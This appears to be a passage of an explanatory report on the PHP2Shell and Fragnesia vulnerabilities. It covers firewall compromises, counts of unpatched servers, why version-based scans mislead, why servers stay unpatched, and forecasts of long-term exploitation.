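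On 19 November, five days before the company's bulletin, PHP repaired an incomplete part of its own October fix. The bulletin does not mention this repair. PAN-OS may not have needed it, or the company may have dealt with it separately. In the bulletin's assurance about the October fixes, "protected" refers to the attack the company had seen, not to every possible variation.

News reports in the last week of November could give the impression of a new wave of attacks. On 26 November, Industrial Cyber Brief, an AI-powered news service, used the words "Exploited now" in a headline. It was relaying a report from BleepingComputer, a security news site, that attackers were combining PHP2Shell and Fragnesia against exposed Palo Alto Networks devices.

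The evidence points mostly to the October attacks. The company's bulletin says that exploitation of Fragnesia "has been observed" but gives no dates or number of victims. *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) tied the fixes to the campaign that hit 25 servers, and The Hacker News gave the same number in its November article. If attackers had compromised many more firewalls in November, these reports would probably have given a higher number. The bulletin was new mainly because it was the first to offer a fix for Fragnesia and stated in the company's own words that attackers had used the flaw against PAN-OS.

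Further attacks in November are still possible. Other groups had a month to study the method after Dream described it, and any exposed firewall without the October fix remained easy to attack with a working exploit.

### Why an update does not remove an intruder

An update repairs the flaw but does not show whether someone had already exploited it, and stolen passwords remain valid. On 22 firewalls, the attackers had left only webshells. If the owner of one installed the hotfix a week later, the new software might have overwritten the webshell, but the owner could not safely assume so. An intruder with root access could also have hidden another way back in or altered the records an administrator would check.

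In its November bulletin, the company told owners of exposed firewalls to upgrade and restrict access, but it did not list signs of an earlier break-in or explain how to look for one. It contacted the customers it believed the attacks had affected, and presumably gave them more specific help. An owner who heard nothing could still have been compromised, because the company could contact only the victims it knew about.

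The attackers' methods in the US network suggest that such an owner should check an exposed firewall for unfamiliar files, accounts and rule changes. The owner should then replace the passwords and keys for every system whose login details the firewall held. The search should come first because an intruder who is still present can copy the new passwords.

Fortinet gave similar advice to owners of ordinary PHP servers, telling them to look for unexplained programs and unusual file access before putting a system back into use. These checks are harder on a firewall because the manufacturer limits what customers can see of the underlying Linux system. Customers may need the manufacturer's help to examine the device properly.

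Owners also had to consider a second PAN-OS flaw from the same month, CVE-2026-0322, which is unrelated to PHP2Shell. Kovacs (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks Patches PAN-OS Zero-Day Exploited for Remote Code Execution*, reported on 15 October that attackers had already used it against some customers' firewalls. The company published technical traces that owners could search for. If a firewall showed signs of an intruder in late October, the attacker might have used either flaw, and an owner who looked only for PHP2Shell could have missed a break-in through CVE-2026-0322.

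## Unpatched websites and the warnings of lasting compromise

Two weeks after PHP released its October updates, tens of millions of servers were still unpatched, according to published estimates, and several commentators expected attackers to keep using PHP2Shell for months. Nobody has shown that attackers took over large numbers of these servers. The warnings are mostly about what could happen later, after most people have stopped paying attention.

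### Estimates of the number of exposed servers

On the night of the leak, Webb estimated in *PHP Core RCE Zero Day CVE-2026-109618/109619 Critical Fix* (2026) that about 884,000 hosts were running end-of-life versions of PHP and would get no fix. On 30 October, Arghire put the number of exposed and potentially affected instances at over 22.6 million. A few days later, the security company Kaspersky wrote in *PHP2Shell: what we know about the threat two weeks later* (2026) that nearly 30 million servers still lacked the update.

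The last two figures probably come from different ways of counting, so they give a rough idea of the scale but do not show a trend. The second is about a third higher than the first, but the number of vulnerable servers almost certainly did not rise that much in about a week while administrators were installing updates.

Webb's figure covers only end-of-life versions, but it still looks too low. It would be about 4% of Arghire's 22.6 million, and other evidence suggests that old versions are much more common. Before PHP2Shell became public, the internet-scanning company Censys examined more than 316,500 WordPress sites that showed both their WordPress and PHP versions. In Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?*, the most common PHP version was 7.4, which has had no official fixes since 2022. Only about 94,000 of the sites, or 30%, were on a current PHP patch.

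That survey covered only sites that reveal both version numbers, which most WordPress sites do not. Owners who leave both visible may also be less careful about updates, so the share of up-to-date sites across the whole web could be higher than 30%. But the survey does show that outdated PHP was common long before PHP2Shell became known. Many of the owners who ignored the October update had probably ignored earlier ones too.

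Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* shows patching progress by country, network and PHP version, with hourly updates. For supported branches, it also groups services by whether they are one release behind, two to five behind, or six or more behind. The last group is the most worrying because, on a branch with monthly releases, a server six releases behind has gone about half a year without an update. A single emergency is unlikely to prompt its operator to patch it.

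There appears to be no widely reported worldwide total from after early November, so it is unclear how far the number had fallen by December.

### How scanners tell whether a server is patched

Many web servers include their PHP version in a header sent with each page. Browsers do not display this header, but a scanner can read it and compare the version with the list of fixed ones. The Censys tracker sorts services by this reported version.

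A direct test for the flaws would be more accurate. But it would mean sending something close to an attack to millions of machines without their owners' permission, and a test for a memory error could crash some of them.

Version numbers can mislead because some Linux suppliers add security fixes to the PHP version they already ship instead of moving customers to a newer one. This practice, called backporting, avoids other changes that might break a customer's website. According to *PHP2Shell: how to confirm your PHP server is actually patched* (2026), from the developer site PixelsTech, a fully patched server on Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used version of Linux, still shows its PHP version as 8.3.6. The PHP project released its own fix in 8.3.36, so a scanner that compares the two numbers will wrongly mark the server as vulnerable.

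The table uses the package versions that PixelsTech listed.

| System with the fix installed | PHP version on it | PHP project's first fixed version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ubuntu 26.10 | 8.5.9 | 8.5.12 |
| Ubuntu 26.04 | 8.5.4 | 8.5.12 |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | 8.3.6 | 8.3.36 |
| Ubuntu 22.04 | 8.1.2 | None |
| Debian 13 | 8.4.27 | 8.4.27 |
| Debian 12 | 8.2.35 | 8.2.35 |

A simple comparison works for Debian, another version of Linux, but fails for every Ubuntu release in the table. Ubuntu 22.04 is the most confusing case because it uses PHP 8.1, for which the PHP project issues no official release. A scanner may therefore list the server as unfixable even though Ubuntu has already fixed it. Many web servers run Ubuntu, so this error could account for a substantial part of the 22.6 million or the 30 million.

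Servers that hide their version cause the opposite problem, because they may still be vulnerable but a scanner has no version to check. Censys lets users of its tracker include or exclude these servers. Including them all would overstate the number of vulnerable servers, and excluding them would miss some.

The totals also use different units. Censys counts services, and one machine can run several. Webb counted hosts, Kaspersky referred to servers, and Arghire's figure was for instances. None of these is the same as a website, since a hosting company can keep thousands of small sites on one machine. By 29 October the differences had drawn enough attention for Censys to publish an article about them, *Censys takes census of the Internet like no one else* (Lake, 2026), which also explained how the company maps the internet.

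The Censys tracker lists the October releases as the fixed versions, so a server whose owner updated in October but didn't install the November fixes could appear as patched and still need an important repair.

### Why many servers stay unpatched

Owners of sites on PHP 8.1 or earlier have the hardest update, because they usually have to move to a newer branch. Code written for PHP 7 can stop working on PHP 8, so someone has to test the site and perhaps rewrite parts of it. For a small club or a shop that last paid a developer in 2019, the work may cost more than the site seems worth.

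According to PixelsTech, the PHP project published minimal fixes for the old 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 branches as source code, for people who build PHP themselves. A hosting company or a maker of network equipment can use source code, but the owner of a small website usually can't. Ubuntu's fix for 8.1 is more practical for most people because it arrives through ordinary system updates. The PHP project released no fix for versions older than 7.4, although Tzadik and colleagues had traced the flaws back to PHP 5.4.

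The number of unsupported sites will soon grow. PHP 8.2 received the October fix, but the project's support for it ends on 31 December 2026. After that, a site on 8.2 that was up to date in October will need to move to a newer branch to get official fixes for new flaws.

Some sites have no one left to make these decisions. A website can stay online for years after a project ends or a business closes, as long as the hosting bill is charged to someone's card. Urgent warnings from governments and security companies do not reach an owner who has forgotten the site exists.

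Other owners depend on a hosting company. One company can protect a huge number of sites at once, as WordPress.com did, but a careless host can leave all its customers exposed. A host that lets customers choose their PHP version may also keep an old branch available because some of them would complain if it were removed.

PHP also runs on devices whose owners may not think of them as web servers. "Your 12 year old DLink router uses it", wrote Sanabria, who also listed storage devices, server management tools and company portals. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* that Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Red Hat and others had published advisories by 22 October. However, a manufacturer is unlikely to issue new software for a router it sold 12 years ago.

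Sanabria considered such devices low risk as long as untrusted networks could not reach them, and thought websites on the internet should still take priority. That is sensible, because an attacker has to connect to a device before exploiting it. But in the Palo Alto Networks attacks, many owners had left their firewalls' management pages open to the internet, so those firewalls did not meet Sanabria's condition.

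A website can remain vulnerable after its owner installs the update if the owner forgets to restart PHP. PixelsTech warned that the usual command for checking the PHP version can mislead, because it may report on a different copy of PHP from the one serving the website. Many companies run applications in containers, packages that carry their own copy of PHP. Updating the host machine does not change that copy, so the administrator has to rebuild the container.

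These mistakes are easier to fix than an abandoned site, since the owner has at least tried to update. They can still last a long time, because an owner who believes the job is done has no reason to check again. On Ubuntu 24.04, checking the version number wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the number is the same before and after the fix.

### Forecasts of a long tail of attacks

In late October, SC Media UK reported a warning from John Gallagher, a vice-president at Viakoo, a company that secures connected devices. He expected PHP2Shell to have a "very long tail", with new forms of exploitation coming to light for many months. He said "we are now seeing the first live reports" and wanted security chiefs to concentrate on systems where criminals had already used the flaws.

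Only the remark about live reports describes something that had happened. The many months of further attacks are a forecast. Gallagher's concern about systems that attackers had already entered is reasonable even if there were few, because they would need more than an update.

SC World, the American sister site of SC Media UK, ran an opinion piece titled *PHP2Shell: we're only at the beginning*. The title's prediction is hard to test because almost any later attack would seem to confirm it. Sanabria made a more specific forecast, that it seemed "a matter of time" before someone reproduced the private exploits. He would be wrong if nobody did, although he set no deadline.

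*I want my Wednesday back*, by the freelance developer and security specialist Luitjes (2026), was much more critical of the alarm but came to a related conclusion about small sites. Luitjes thought that attacking a busy website could take days of noisy trial and error, which its owner would probably notice. Busy sites also tend to have filters that limit suspicious traffic. An attacker "might get lucky" against a very quiet site that has no such protection, shows its version number and uses settings close to the defaults.

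Luitjes said he was not an exploit developer and that readers should treat his analysis with caution, but it fits the evidence from Karimi's decoys. It also means that the sites least likely to be updated could be among the easiest to attack. Luitjes suggested that the original announcement should have told owners of low-traffic sites to update especially quickly, although many of them would not have seen it.

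Luitjes mainly criticized AI security companies that had urged everyone to patch within 15 minutes. He expected that "people and agents will come up with clever techniques" to make the attacks more efficient eventually, but saw no sign that this would happen within minutes of the release. He was right that it would not happen that quickly, but it is not yet known whether attackers will find those techniques.

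### From an exposed site to a lasting compromise

Showing that an unpatched server was compromised requires separate evidence. The 22.6 million total counts servers that reported an old version number. Some may have a backported fix or a filter in front of them, and attackers may never have sent others a working exploit. The exposure counts cannot distinguish these servers from ones that an attacker has entered.

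Updating PHP would not remove an attacker who had already got into a site, just as patching a firewall would not. A webshell on a PHP site is usually a PHP file. The update repairs PHP itself but does not change the site's files, so the repaired PHP will still run the webshell.

A version scan would list a server as patched even if it had been compromised before the update. The number of exposed servers could therefore fall while the number of compromised ones stayed the same. Kaspersky told owners to install the updates and check their logs for signs of a breach, which was good advice for any server that had been online and unpatched for days.

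The argument that compromises will last is strongest for abandoned sites. An owner who never installs updates is also unlikely to read logs, notice an unfamiliar file or change a password. A company might discover an intruder within weeks, but on an abandoned site the intruder could remain until the hosting company shuts the site down or the owner stops paying for it. Criminals might still use the site to send spam, host a fake login page or attack other machines.

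A single small site is worth too little to an attacker to justify hours of work. Criminals who want thousands of them need an attack that runs automatically and works on ordinary settings. The exploits that were public by the end of October did not work that way. If someone outside the research firms built and shared an equivalent of the Trail of Bits exploit, the main obstacle to mass compromise would be gone.

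AI could make it easier to adapt an exploit to each target, as it did for Wiz's researchers, although they already understood the flaws well. Criminals would also have to deal with many different old versions. A site on PHP 5.6 may have no official patch and still be hard to attack. It could become easier to attack, and its owner would then have no easy way to respond.

The warnings are therefore plausible. Millions of servers will probably have the flaws for a long time, and some of their owners will never notice an intruder. But the warnings depend on attackers getting an easy and reliable exploit while those servers are still online, which is uncertain. Attackers have plenty of time to find one, because an abandoned server stays vulnerable indefinitely.

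### An earlier PHP flaw, nine months after the fix

CVE-2024-4577, an unrelated PHP flaw, gives some idea of how long servers can stay unpatched. It let attackers run commands on Windows servers that used PHP through CGI, an older way of connecting PHP to a web server. PHP fixed the flaw in June 2024. In March 2025, after widespread reports of mass exploitation, Censys searched for servers that might still be vulnerable and found 19,439.

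The figure is approximate for much the same reasons as the PHP2Shell counts. Censys searched for Windows machines with an unfixed version of PHP 8.1, 8.2 or 8.3, but some of those machines would not have used CGI and so would have been safe. The search left out older branches such as 7.4, so it might have missed other vulnerable machines. Censys also counted unpatched servers whether or not they were infected, so the figure does not show how many servers attackers controlled.

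Even so, the case supports two parts of Gallagher's warning. Thousands of servers appear to have gone unpatched for nine months, and attackers were still interested in the flaw at the end of that time, so an administrator who had stopped worrying by the autumn of 2024 would have done so too early.

It is less useful for predicting how many PHP2Shell victims there will be. Censys was responding to mass exploitation of CVE-2024-4577, which happened because attackers had a working method. They did not yet have an equivalent for PHP2Shell on ordinary websites. The 19,439 figure also cannot be used to calculate a patching rate, because it comes without a comparable count from June 2024.

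Many more servers are at risk this time, mainly because CVE-2024-4577 affected only certain Windows machines. If, for illustration, 1% of the 22.6 million instances were still vulnerable nine months after the October fixes, that would be 226,000, more than 11 times as many as Censys found in 2025. In the Censys survey of WordPress sites, 70% were not on a current PHP patch, which suggests the real share could be much higher.

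### How the warnings looked by December

Within a week of the release, people began to doubt the most alarming predictions. On 27 October, Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that the security community faced more scrutiny because the threats it had warned about were slow to appear. Sophos had already noted that the feared mass exploitation had not happened, and Calderone agreed that this was not the "internet is burning" moment people had worried about.

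These replies are consistent with Gallagher's prediction, because Sophos and Calderone were describing the first week and Gallagher was predicting the following months. The replies do contradict the companies that had told everyone to patch within 15 minutes or face disaster. SC Media UK cautioned that a large company might already have been a victim without anyone having reported it.

Some people were already calling October "Black October" when Irei asked on 3 December whether the industry had overreacted. A low number of known victims does not settle the question, because quick action may have prevented a disaster. The same argument comes up after many successful warnings.

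The exposure counts make that explanation less convincing for the web as a whole. If tens of millions of servers, or even a large fraction of that number, were still vulnerable two weeks after the release, attackers had plenty of targets. The lack of a reliable exploit was probably a more important reason mass compromise did not follow. Fast patching may have mattered much more for banks, governments and large websites, because a skilled attacker would have been willing to spend days on one of them.

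Some of the longer-term warnings looked more credible by late November. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described a later PHP flaw that reopened a route attackers could have used in October. Gallagher had expected new forms of exploitation to emerge over many months, and researchers had found a related weakness after one month. However, the article does not establish that anyone had used phpAfterShell against a real site.

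The new flaw meant more work for owners who had followed the October warnings. Kaspersky had already told readers in early November to install a second round of patches, and PHP released more fixes on 19 November. Well-run servers get each round first, and abandoned ones fall further behind. Some owners who rushed to patch in October and then saw no disaster may also have responded more slowly the next time.

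Irei's article appeared six weeks after PHP released the fixes. That was late enough to show that predictions of immediate mass compromise were wrong, but too soon to test a forecast that covered many months. For CVE-2024-4577, the reports of mass exploitation that led Censys to search again came nine months after the fix. Nine months after the PHP2Shell fixes would be July 2027.
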